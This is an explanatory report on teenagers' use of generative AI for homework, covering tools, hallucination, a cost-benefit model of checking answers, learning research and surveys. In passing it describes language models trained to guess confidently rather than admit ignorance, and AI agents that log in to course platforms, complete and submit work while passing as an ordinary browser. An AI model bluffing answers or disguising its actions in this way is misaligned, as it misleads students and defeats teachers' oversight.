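# Teenagers' Use of Generative AI for Schoolwork: Time Saved, Checking and Authorship

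## What teenagers hand to AI, and what schoolwork is for

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or worked solutions on request. Teenagers mostly use it through chatbots, programs that reply to typed questions in ordinary sentences, and most surveyed teenagers now use it for schoolwork. In the United States, 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds do, according to *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a release from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. A chatbot can explain a theorem, suggest a plan for an essay or write the whole essay in seconds.

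When teenagers use AI to save time on schoolwork, many put off or skip checking whether the output is right and making the work their own. For *Intergenerational AI Literacy in Korean Immigrant Families*, Seo, Womack and Ammari (2025) interviewed ten parents and ten teenagers around New York. They use the term "convenient critical deferment" for teenagers postponing critical judgement of AI output because it is useful now. In their account, teenagers can still think critically but choose when to do so, while weighing the tool's usefulness against worries about accuracy, voice and authorship.

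### The tools at the end of 2026

The most familiar tools are general chatbots: ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, and Doubao from the Chinese company ByteDance. None began as a school product, but their makers now market them directly to schools and teenagers. In August 2026 Google opened Gemini to school students of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that American schools then had to decide whether to allow it.

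In the same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features that switch on when the company estimates that a user is under 18 or the user gives an age from 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a Study Mode, in which ChatGPT replies with guiding questions, steps and short knowledge checks instead of a solution. The company supports this approach by pointing to research showing that people remember more when they recall and explain material than when they reread it. A homework reminder steers students towards Study Mode when a request looks like a shortcut, and a parent or teenager can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode.

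Teenagers can still easily get a finished answer from ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests that included 40 homework requests on each of two accounts, one for a 13-year-old and one for a 17-year-old. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and is partly funded by companies whose products it tests. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% before the launch. In Study Mode, a pop-up often offered a button labelled "Show me the answer", and students who didn't click it got tutoring. Study Hours add a short prefix to each message, which a teenager can delete.

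Students who never set out to use AI still get AI answers in search results. Google places a summary called AI Overview at the top of many results pages, and attaching a photo or file to a search opens a chatbot called AI Mode. Users cannot turn off either one. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Google Search*, testers gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half of them maths problem sets and half humanities essays, and it returned a complete answer, ready to hand in, every time.

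Writing assistants such as Grammarly started out correcting spelling and grammar, but they now write as well. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a New York Times report, lists Grammarly with ChatGPT and Gemini among the tools that will write an entire essay when a student asks.

Tutoring bots are chatbots set up to give hints and ask questions. The best known is Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Demand for it has been weak so far. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors?* points to a study of Khanmigo under the headline that students don't want to use it. Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, attributes this to designers, who keep placing a button for careful teaching right beside one marked "Do everything for me" (Toppo, 2026, *The End of Homework?*).

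Agents go further than chatbots because they operate a browser or a whole computer. Furze, an education consultant, judges in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that the first fully functional agents are now on general sale; two years earlier he had seen only a restricted research version. Most reports of what agents can do in online courses come from colleges. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes how an agent uses the student's own password to log in to Canvas, a platform on which teachers set and collect work. It then opens the course materials, completes quizzes and assignments and submits them, while passing itself off as an ordinary browser. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent checked the to-do list in Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. Another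 product, Einstein, was advertised as also able to join class discussions and reply to fellow students, according to Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*.

Educators have asked AI companies to make agents identify themselves on such platforms. The companies have not done so, and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, argued that identification would put students' privacy and security at risk, as IT之家 relates. Nothing about the method confines it to universities. The Modern Language Association, the American body for teachers of language and literature, warned in October 2025 that agents complete assignments "without any student involvement", and a member of its AI task force expects secondary schools to face the same thing, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*

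### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train on an enormous body of text until it captures which words tend to follow which. The model builds each reply piece by piece, picking each piece according to how probable it is after the text so far. Where thousands of pages repeat a fact, the probable continuation is also the true one. Errors arise with facts that follow no pattern and appear on few pages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the newly trained model to give false dates for at least a fifth of birthdays, and those dates read as smoothly as true ones. When they asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it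 knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later stages of training reduce such errors without removing them. Developers tune and rank models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise equal one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that training models on people's ratings of their answers also encourages such errors, because people prefer answers that agree with them.

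Tools that search the web before answering have firmer material to work from, and Google's AI Mode was right on at least nine in ten questions with a settled answer. They can still mislead students. They compress several pages into one paragraph, so a student who follows a link may find that the page does not quite support the sentence beside it. When testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute repeatedly put the same history questions to Google's AI features, 43% of the repeated questions got answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective, though all the answers appeared in the same confident format.

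A student has to look outside an AI answer to learn whether it is right. Checking means testing the answer for errors against one's own knowledge, another source or another person. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure hardly counts, because both replies come from the same system.

### Homework as product and as practice

Homework produces something for the teacher to mark, such as an essay or a page of solutions, and it changes the student through the practice of making it. Yvette Renteria, a former teacher and principal now at Common Sense Media, puts nearly all the value in the practice. She told Fowler, in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, that when she set essays, students were learning to understand other perspectives, build an argument and master their emotions, and the five-page paper was the smallest part of it. Teachers rarely need the essay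 itself and collect it as evidence that the student has done the thinking.

That evidence was never fully reliable. In surveys of nearly 30,000 American high school students by Challenge Success, a school reform project with roots at Stanford, 32.7% admitted to copying someone's homework in the past month, almost exactly the share who admitted to using AI without permission. Denise Pope, who co-founded the project, concludes that students are replacing one shortcut with another. Reich also blames older habits, chiefly grading homework for completion instead of thinking. But students can copy only if a classmate has done the work and will share it, whereas with a chatbot they can get a new answer each time without a classmate's help.

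AI can produce finished schoolwork without the student getting the practice, and there are signs that this is happening. Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and co-workers analysed 3.2 million maths problems from a decade of use of ALEKS, an online learning platform. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but they have to work on graph problems on the screen. After ChatGPT came out, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. The difference disappeared in supervised tests. Toppo reports that the odds of a correct answer to the word problems fell by 25% when the researchers looked at what students had retained. This before-and-after comparison cannot show which students used AI, but a general decline in effort would not easily explain the difference between the two types of problem. *Study finds AI boosted homework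 scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in China in which homework marks also rose while exam results fell.

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using a tool to do mental work that one would otherwise do unaided. Shopping lists and calculators are everyday examples, and offloading is not wrong in itself. A calculator does little harm to physics homework, which is not meant to practise long division, but it defeats the purpose of a worksheet on long division. Outsourcing is the extreme case, in which the AI produces the answer and the student hands it in with little or no work on it.

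In writing, voice consists of the features of wording, argument and opinion that make a text recognisably its writer's. Authorship means having made the choices in the work and being able to answer for them. A student may have one without the other. For example, a teenager who makes every decision about an essay but has a chatbot write it, and keeps its bland phrasing, has a fair claim to authorship but little voice.

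### One essay, five ways of using a chatbot

Suppose a 16-year-old has a history essay due tomorrow on why Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped to reveal the structure of DNA, received so little credit in her lifetime. Without AI, the essay would take the student four hours: one to read, half an hour to settle on an argument, two to write and half an hour to revise. She has a chatbot open and could use it in the ways below, which are ordered from light to heavy use. A real student moves between them. Many teenagers in Fowler's survey reported both getting an answer from AI and getting help without being given the answer.

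She might begin by asking AI for possible explanations of Franklin's missing credit. It might suggest that colleagues passed her data around without telling her, that she died young, or that science in the 1950s made little room for women. She picks two and starts reading. This saves most of the half hour she would have spent finding an argument. It also gets her past the blank page, which *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (Rogers, 2025) counts as a real benefit for students who struggle to begin. But she no longer has to come up with possibilities before she knows which is right, and Fowler considers this work part of the learning. The AI may also leave out important explanations. When the Youth AI Safety Institute put 36 questions about Franklin's contribution to Google's AI features, most answers named her X-ray work, but only one gave a systemic reason for the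 missing credit. A student who starts from an answer without that reason may never think of it. She still does the reading and writing herself, and chooses between the explanations.

Or she writes the draft herself and asks for feedback on it. The chatbot might reply that her second paragraph makes a claim without evidence and that her ending repeats her opening. This saves hardly any of the four hours, and acting on the comments may add to them. She does save the wait for a teacher, who will not read a draft at ten in the evening. But she skips the work of rereading her own text as a stranger would and finding the weak places unaided. Ashley Kannan, who teaches eighth-grade history in Illinois, has students use a chatbot this way in his lessons, asking it how a piece is weak and how it could be stronger. The risk is that the chatbot will then offer to fix the paragraph for her.

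When a student corrects an AI answer, the chatbot writes the essay first and she then improves it with what she knows. Two hours of writing shrink to perhaps forty minutes of reading and repair, and she may also skip the hour of reading that would have come before. She no longer builds an argument or discovers halfway down the page that it does not hold, but she does have to check the chatbot's work. Rogers cites a survey of adult office workers who reported spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it. Those adults were working in their own jobs, however, while a student is new to the subject. If the draft has Franklin sharing the 1962 Nobel Prize, she will catch the mistake only if she knows, or looks up, that Franklin died in 1958. Correcting a draft properly is demanding and can take up most of the time it was meant to save.

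A student who rewords a chatbot's essay on Rosalind Franklin spends about half an hour putting each sentence into words she would use. She gets some practice in phrasing but skips the reading, the argument and the structure. Rewording is easy to mistake for checking, perhaps because it feels like work, but it leaves the claims unchanged, so the chatbot's false claim about a Nobel Prize stays in the essay. The essay sounds like her but doesn't contain her opinions. If her teacher asks why she put Franklin's colleagues before Franklin's early death, she can't answer, because she didn't choose the order.

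Pasting in an AI's answer takes a student five minutes and saves nearly the whole evening. She reads the question, copies it into the chatbot and copies the essay back. She gets none of the practice the teacher intended and has no chance of catching an error, but the essay may still earn a good mark. She does have to open the assignment, whereas a student who tells an AI agent to do the homework may never find out what it was, as Mills points out in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*.

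## Why a student short of time would put off checking

The student who pastes a chatbot's essay on Rosalind Franklin into her homework could still check it before handing it in. Many students would not, though not necessarily out of laziness. Late on a school night, checking can easily take more time than the extra marks are worth.

### What a check costs and what it saves

In terms of marks, checking is worth the time when p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the AI's answer contains an error that matters, q is the chance that the check finds it, and c is the time the check takes. L is the marks the student loses if the error stays in, measured as the extra time she would work to avoid losing them.

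Suppose, for illustration, that one chatbot essay in ten contains an error that would lose her marks (p = 0.1). She knows little about Franklin and would find about half of such errors (q = 0.5). She would give up an hour to save the marks (L = 60 minutes). The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes, but looking up the names and dates takes her 10. On these figures, she does better to hand the essay in unchecked. Checking would be worthwhile only if she valued the marks at more than 200 minutes of work. L is smaller still if her teacher, with a whole class's essays to mark, will probably miss the error too.

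A more reliable chatbot makes checking less worthwhile. If only one essay in fifty contains such an error, the same ten-minute check saves an average of 36 seconds. A student who knows the subject well can do most of the checking as she reads. She notices the false claim about the Nobel Prize without looking anything up. She might catch nine errors in ten in only two minutes.

| Student and chatbot | p | q | L | c | Value of the check | Does it pay? |
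|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the subject, error in 1 essay in 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 min | 10 min | 3 min | No |
| New to the subject, error in 1 essay in 50 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 60 min | 10 min | 0.6 min | No |
| Knows the subject, error in 1 essay in 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 60 min | 2 min | 5.4 min | Yes |
| Knows the subject, error in 1 essay in 50 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 60 min | 2 min | 1.1 min | No |

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on adults in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of doing a task, or of checking the AI's answer, against the ease of agreeing with it. If checking takes about as much effort as the task itself, some people will skip it. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that sometimes picked the wrong one. In one experiment, 114 people earned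 one cent per correct maze in one half and fifty cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. The higher reward raised L, the loss from accepting a wrong answer. In another experiment, the screen drew the AI's route and turned it blue wherever it went through a wall, so errors were hard to miss and checking took almost no effort. None of the 15 people with that display accepted a wrong exit.

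*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the choice between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. Subtracting the value of accepting from the value of verifying gives almost the same rule, except that q becomes the chance of spotting the error multiplied by the chance of solving the task unaided, since finding a wrong answer helps only if the user can then correct it. A student who doubts the sentence about the Nobel Prize but cannot work out what really happened can at best delete it.

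The p she relies on is also only her own estimate. In the model, users learn for certain whether the AI was right only when they verify. If they accept an answer unchecked, they are left with a vaguer and more favorable impression. When Biswas simulated a poor AI, users who saw its errors by verifying ended up trusting it somewhat less than users who did not (0.497 against 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1). A student who never checks therefore has little chance of finding out that she should. For some people the estimate seems close to zero from the start. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some participants who trusted chatbots highly accepted answers unchecked even when they had fact-checking tools, while others tried to check an answer by asking the same chatbot.

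### The practice that homework marks leave out

The rule so far includes only the marks for one essay, but checking also gives the student some practice. To find out whether Franklin won a Nobel Prize, she has to read about who did win it and why, and some of that may stay with her until the exam. If B is the value of this practice in minutes, checking is worthwhile when p × q × L + B is greater than c. If the ten-minute check teaches her as much as eight minutes of revision would, its total value is 11 minutes, so it is worth doing.

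Two students who hand in the same text get the same homework mark, whatever each has learned, so the mark does not reflect B. The exam does, but it comes months later. If she gives a benefit that far off only half its weight tonight, the eight minutes become four, the total falls to seven and she skips the check again.

The same reasoning applies to the whole assignment, where a student can lose far more practice. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a model in which working on a task takes effort and builds skill, while delegating it to AI does neither. The AI's output is equally good whatever the student's skill, but a skilled student gets more out of each hour of her own work. So a student who delegates for a term comes to the next assignment with less skill than she could have had, which makes delegating it more attractive.

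### Needing the knowledge that the homework was for

To check an answer, a student often needs the knowledge that the homework was meant to teach. The less she knows about Franklin, the harder it is for her to see what is wrong with an essay on Franklin. If she pastes the essay in unchecked, she will be no better at checking the next one.

In Biswas's model, the AI makes more mistakes on harder tasks, users find a smaller share of them, and each check takes more effort. With a poor AI, a measure of how often and how badly users accept flawed answers unchecked rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest. These figures come from a simulation based on the model's assumptions, so they don't measure how often real students go wrong.

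Some schoolwork escapes the circle because an answer is much easier to test than to produce. A student who cannot solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can still put the chatbot's answer, 3, back into the equation and see that 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. This takes half a minute, although it doesn't show that 2 is also a solution. There is no such test for an essay about why a scientist got too little credit. The student can get the knowledge she lacks from a textbook, a parent or a teacher, but each adds to c.

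### Effort, memory and confidence

Few students would multiply probabilities to decide whether to check an answer. In their research review *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) conclude that people offload more mental work when a task would be demanding to do unaided, and that they are also guided by their opinion of their own abilities, which can be wrong. Risko explains in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* that people who can store something on a computer probably won't put much effort into remembering it.

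A later review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, describes an experiment that compares people's choices with the best possible ones. Participants had to remember instructions while moving numbered circles around a screen. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each item they remembered, or set a reminder and earn fewer. Someone who remembers 55% of the items unaided averages 5.5 points an item. If they remember every item with reminders, they should refuse a reminder worth 5 points and take one worth 6. Across several studies, people set reminders more often than was best for their scores.

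Gilbert and colleagues give several reasons for this. Participants tended to underrate their own memory. They also disliked the effort of remembering, since paying them for good performance reduced the bias but did not remove it. In one study, people who had to use reminders in the first half tended to keep using them out of habit when they could choose. Moving circles for a few seconds is very different from writing an essay, but a student who thinks she is bad at writing has a similar reason to hand over more of it than she needs to, and one who used a chatbot all autumn may keep using it in spring out of habit.

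However, people can also value effort. Rogers draws on what psychologists call the effort paradox, in which people avoid effort but value things more for having worked at them, such as furniture they have put together themselves. Rogers describes a study in which 20 people tried two AI assistants for investment decisions. One made recommendations, and the other responded only after the user had written down a reason for the decision. People found the writing a burden but valued having done it. A student who takes pride in her own essays would set c lower.

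Research on memory shows most clearly what a student loses by handing her work over to AI. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group spent four study periods reading it, about fourteen times in all. Another read it about three times in a single period, then tried three times to write down everything they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the group that had only read recalled more, 83% of the ideas against 71%. A week later, the group that had tested itself recalled more, 61% against 40%. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, an effect known as retrieval practice.

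A student who reads through a chatbot's essay is like the group that only read. Writing her own is not quite the same as the self-testing, because at home she usually has her notes open, but she still has to recall things, put them in order and notice what she cannot explain. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, describe a related benefit, the generation effect, in which people remember an answer better when they produce it than when they are shown it. By looking up something you could have worked out, they write, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity".

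Bjork and Bjork call such obstacles desirable difficulties because they slow a learner down now but help her remember later. Mixing different kinds of problem in one practice session is another example. In a study they cite, students who learned formulas for the volumes of solids in mixed order solved 63% of new problems a week later, compared with 20% for students who learned one formula at a time. Learners tend to misjudge these methods because they go by how well practice is going, and practice feels smoother without the difficulties. Homework marks can mislead a student in the same way, because they also reflect performance at the time.

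Text that reads easily can also make students too sure that they understand it. Bjork and Bjork note that rereading a chapter makes it feel familiar, which people mistake for understanding. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, the students who reread a passage were the most confident that they would remember it a week later, but they remembered the least. A chatbot's prose reads easily the first time, so a student may feel she has followed an argument that she could not reproduce or defend.

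An experiment with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university supports this. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave them short problems in logic, reading data and judging sources. Some could consult ChatGPT, whose final advice was wrong in a third of cases. These students accepted 62.4% of the wrong advice, and they reported average confidence of 76 out of 100 in their final answers, compared with 68 for students working alone. Others with the same access also had to answer three short questions before deciding, including which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency. They accepted 39.7% of the wrong advice, and the questions added about 18 seconds a problem. That is much less time than a ten-minute search for sources, and the cost rule would favour the questions in many cases.

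Ren's effect sizes may be unreliable because the published figures are inconsistent. Ren reports that students with open access matched ChatGPT's advice on 59% of problems. Given how often they followed wrong advice, they could have got only about half the problems right, but Ren reports 72%. AI also does not always make people overconfident. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* found overconfidence when people handed over only judgement, and underconfidence when they handed over both memory and judgement.

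Age may also play a part. Planning and self-control are still developing in the teenage years, and a student who knows she ought to check may find it hard to do so. Gilbert and colleagues review a study in which children aged about 7 to 13 had either one thing or three things to remember. Children under nine knew that they would forget more with three, but they did not set more reminders. Those aged 11 and over, around the start of secondary school, did. The task lasted seconds, so it cannot show whether a 15-year-old has the same trouble when an exam is five months away. Adults in the maze experiments skipped checks too, so immaturity is not needed to explain the behaviour. The interviewed teenagers who showed what Seo and colleagues call convenient critical deferment may be doing much the same as adults, but with less practice.

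### When handing work over helps

A student who offloads the dull part of a task may have more attention left for the hard part. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who could save one list of words on a computer learned the next list with less interference from the first. Reminders also work very well. In one study that Gilbert and colleagues review, people forgot about 45% of the things they intended to do without reminders and about 5% with them. The reviewers think fears of lasting mental decline are overstated because the evidence comes from short experiments, and they point out that going without a useful tool also does harm.

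*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) reports experiments in which people copied a coloured pattern on a screen. Relying on the screen improved their immediate performance but left them with a poorer memory of what they had offloaded. As with a calculator, the poorer memory matters only if the teacher set the homework to practise what the student hands over to AI.

Handing part of the work to a chatbot can also make a task possible. Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to overcome it. A student who understands nothing in the Franklin question gains little from spending an evening stuck on it, and an explanation from a chatbot may enable her to write the essay.

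The best support for this side comes from an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave each student up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer rooms allowed AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, students from those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead. They had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

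Contractor and Reyes explain the result with a model in which AI can act as a tutor or a ghostwriter. As a tutor, it makes each minute of reading more productive. As a ghostwriter, it makes the quality of the essay no longer depend on the student's own work, so she puts in less effort and learns less. Across the whole group, the gain from tutoring was larger than the loss from ghostwriting. Students who mainly had ChatGPT write for them handed in better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. The comparison is weak because these students made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and had chosen for themselves how to use the tool.

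The conditions also favoured learning. The students had put their phones away, knew a test was coming and could earn money by doing well. They could not leave early even if they finished, so they had little reason to hurry. A teenager at home who saves two hours can spend them however she likes.

### Classmates who already use AI

Classmates' use of AI can put a student who writes her own work at a disadvantage. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found that reported use among secondary students in one Chinese county rose from almost nothing in 2022 to around 80% by June 2025. Where most of a class hands in polished work, a teacher may come to expect it, and an honest but clumsy essay looks worse by comparison. The student who writes her own essay may then spend longer on it and get a lower mark.

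Classmates also affect what seems normal. Biswas simulated 400 users who could see how often those around them accepted AI answers unchecked. As the weight users gave to this rose from zero to the highest value tested, the share of answers they verified fell from 29% to 0.2%. Exposure to other people's experiences with the AI alone made users' levels of trust more alike but did not change the average amount of unchecked use. Checking collapsed only when seeing others skip it made skipping more appealing, an effect Biswas had built into the model as an assumption.

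That assumption is plausible for a school, where teenagers can easily tell each other that a chatbot did the worksheet in a minute, but nobody sees a classmate look up three dates at home. The simulation also suggests that easier checking would not be enough. When users saw others accepting answers unchecked, making checks much easier raised the share of verified answers only from 4% to 12%. Making the people who did check highly visible led nearly everyone to check. No one has yet shown that a real class would behave this way.

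### Three predictions

If teenagers roughly weigh the time checking takes against its benefit, they should check more when more depends on the answer and when they know the subject better. For example, a student would check an essay that counts towards her final grade more carefully than a weekly worksheet, and would check more in her best subject than in her worst. If students check equally rarely whatever the stakes, habit or blind trust is a better explanation.

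A gap should also open between homework marks and exam marks, because AI improves the work students hand in, while closed-book exams, taken under supervision without notes, devices or AI, depend on what students have practised. The gap should be largest for students who hand over the most work to AI, and it should grow as they miss more practice. The Chinese homework and exam results from Strömberg and colleagues, described in the previous section, fit this pattern. If exam marks rose along with homework marks, that would count against the prediction, because it would mean students were learning a good deal from the answers they were given.

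The harm should depend on whether AI replaces a student's effort or shifts it to other work. A student who has a chatbot tidy her references and spends the saved half hour on her argument should lose little and may gain. If she has it write the argument and spends the evening on her phone, she should do worse in the exam, even if her essay is just as good. Strömberg and colleagues report only small losses among AI users who kept up the time they spent on homework. That time is only a rough guide to effort, though, because a student can also spend an hour rewording sentences she has not understood.

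## What surveys say about use, checking and rewriting

Surveys reach far more teenagers than interviews or experiments do, so they are the best source on how common each use of AI is. Their estimates of how many teenagers use AI for schoolwork range from 24% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers asked different questions.

### How many use AI for schoolwork

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 online between 25 September and 9 October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Of all the teenagers, 23% said they did a little of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% some of it and 10% all or most of it. That 10% is nearly one in five of those who had used chatbots for schoolwork.

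Pew asked only about ChatGPT in its earlier surveys, in which 13% of teens (2023) and 26% (2024) said they had used it for schoolwork. In 2025 it asked about all chatbots, so some of the rise to 54% comes from counting others such as Gemini and Copilot.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, measured growth over a shorter period by asking about homework in May and December 2025. News reports usually quote the rise from 48% to 62% given in *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), but the December sample of 1,214 people (MeriTalk SLG, 2026) covered ages 12 to 29 and included college students. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) gives a rise from 30% to 46% among middle school students, roughly aged 11 to 14, and from 49% to 60% among high school students. College students' use hardly changed. Each school level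 is only part of the sample, so these figures could be several points out, but the 16-point rise among middle school students is probably too large to be chance.

The 70% figure in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) comes from a survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the survey from 30 April to 14 May 2026. The report describes an AI tool broadly, as a website or app that "simulates human intelligence" to solve problems, produce content, analyse data or automate tasks. Teenagers could count use in class as well as at home.

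Two months earlier, Common Sense Media (2026) had asked an even broader question in a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It asked how often, if ever, they used AI for help with schoolwork, and it counted the summaries at the top of search results as AI. Among AI users, 91% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 94% of 16- to 17-year-olds had used it for schoolwork at least occasionally, which is about 81% and 86% of everyone in those age groups.

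The widest gap is in Britain, where both figures come from the same publisher. Oxford University Press, which sells school textbooks and is developing AI tools for learning, surveyed 2,000 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 2025 and found that 80% used AI in their schoolwork (Tomescu, *Teaching the AI-native generation*, 2025). In a larger survey a year later, 24% said they regularly seek out AI tools for homework (Oxford University Press, *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*, 2026).

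The Jed Foundation, an American youth mental health charity, surveyed the largest sample, 5,560 middle and high school students. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) reports that 58% of them used AI for schoolwork. The students came from 21 schools that take part in the foundation's programmes, so the result is not nationally representative, though it falls within RAND's range for the same school levels.

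| Source | When | Who answered | What the question counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 in the US, aged 13–17 | Has used chatbots for help with schoolwork | 54% |
| Prothero (RAND) | Dec 2025 | US school students within a sample of 1,214 aged 12–29 | Uses AI for homework | 46% middle school, 60% high school |
| EconoTimes (Jed Foundation) | Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | 5,560 students in 21 US schools | Uses AI for schoolwork | 58% |
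| Common Sense Media, census | March 2026 | 1,204 in the US, aged 9–17 | Ever uses any AI, search summaries included, for schoolwork | about 81% at 13–15, 86% at 16–17 |
| Common Sense Media, schoolwork survey | Apr–May 2026 | 1,017 in the US, aged 13–17 | Uses AI tools for schoolwork, in class or at home | 70% |
| Tomescu (Oxford University Press) | 2025 | 2,000 in the UK, aged 13–18 | Uses AI in schoolwork | 80% |
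| Oxford University Press | 2026 | 3,100 in the UK, aged 13–18 | Regularly seeks out AI tools for homework | 24% |

### Why the figures conflict

Part of the difference between American surveys comes from what counts as AI. In Common Sense Media's May survey, 70% of teenagers used some form of AI for schoolwork, and 68% of those users used general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. That is about 48% of all teenagers, close to Pew's 54% for chatbots. Among the same users, 41% named a reading or writing assistant such as Grammarly, and some of them presumably used nothing else. Common Sense Media counts those teenagers as AI users, but Pew does not.

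Most of the British gap arises because the 2025 figure counted any use of AI, while the 2026 figure counted only pupils who regularly seek it out. A pupil who asked ChatGPT a single physics question would count in the first but not the second. In the 2026 survey, 34% said they use AI for homework if a teacher suggests it, and 13% if their friends do. Many of these pupils would also have said yes in 2025. The 2025 figure covered all schoolwork, while the later one covered homework. Some press coverage exaggerated the contradiction. City AM's *Oxford University Press finds half of UK students fooled by AI* says the 80% "regularly" use AI, a word that does not appear in the publisher's own account. The two results therefore give no reason to think that use in Britain collapsed within a year.

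In the March census, about 81% of Americans aged 13 to 15 had ever used AI for schoolwork, but only about 45% did so at least once a week. Among those aged 16 and 17, the weekly figure was about 55%. The weekly figures are a better measure of how many teenagers use AI routinely.

Survey results also differ on how many teenagers turn to AI first. In May 2026, 10% said an AI app or tool was the first thing they usually tried when stuck on schoolwork. In March, 23% of the 9- to 17-year-olds said they would ask an AI chatbot first for help with schoolwork. The figure was 25% for ages 13 to 15 and 38% for ages 16 and 17, so the results for teenagers alone are about 10% in May and 30% in March.

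Much of the difference between the March and May results comes from the answers each survey offered. The May question asked what teenagers usually do, and 25% chose to work the problem out on their own, while 22% chose an internet search. The March question asked whom they would "ask or chat with first" if they had the choice. They could pick a trusted adult, a friend, a chatbot, someone else or no one, but not an internet search. Without the May respondents who worked alone or searched, AI users make up 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 20%. Over half of the searchers (12 of the 22 points) said that their search came with an AI summary. Counting them as AI users gives 22 points out of 62, or 35%. The March result lies between those two. This is only arithmetic on published totals, but it suggests that teenagers' reliance on AI did not double or halve between the surveys.

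The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of those users said they enjoyed it a lot, the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. The institute suggests that young people may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine or word processor. That would fit teenagers who use AI to finish homework sooner.

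All the American surveys finished collecting responses by mid-May 2026, before Google opened Gemini to all school students and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, so they cannot show how either change affected schoolwork.

### What teenagers do with the answer

The May survey is the most useful one on the trade-off between saving time and doing the work, because it listed several ways of handling an AI answer separately. Teenagers who used AI for schoolwork could tick all that applied. The options closely match the ways a student might use a chatbot for an essay on Rosalind Franklin.

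| What teenagers said they use AI for | Share of AI users | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, or a way to start | 45% | about 32% |
| Checking an answer they have finished | 43% | about 30% |
| Feedback on an answer they wrote first | 40% | about 28% |
| Getting an answer and fixing or improving it from what they know | 35% | about 25% |
| Getting an answer and rewriting it to sound like them | 31% | about 22% |
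| Getting an answer and using it as it is | 25% | about 18% |

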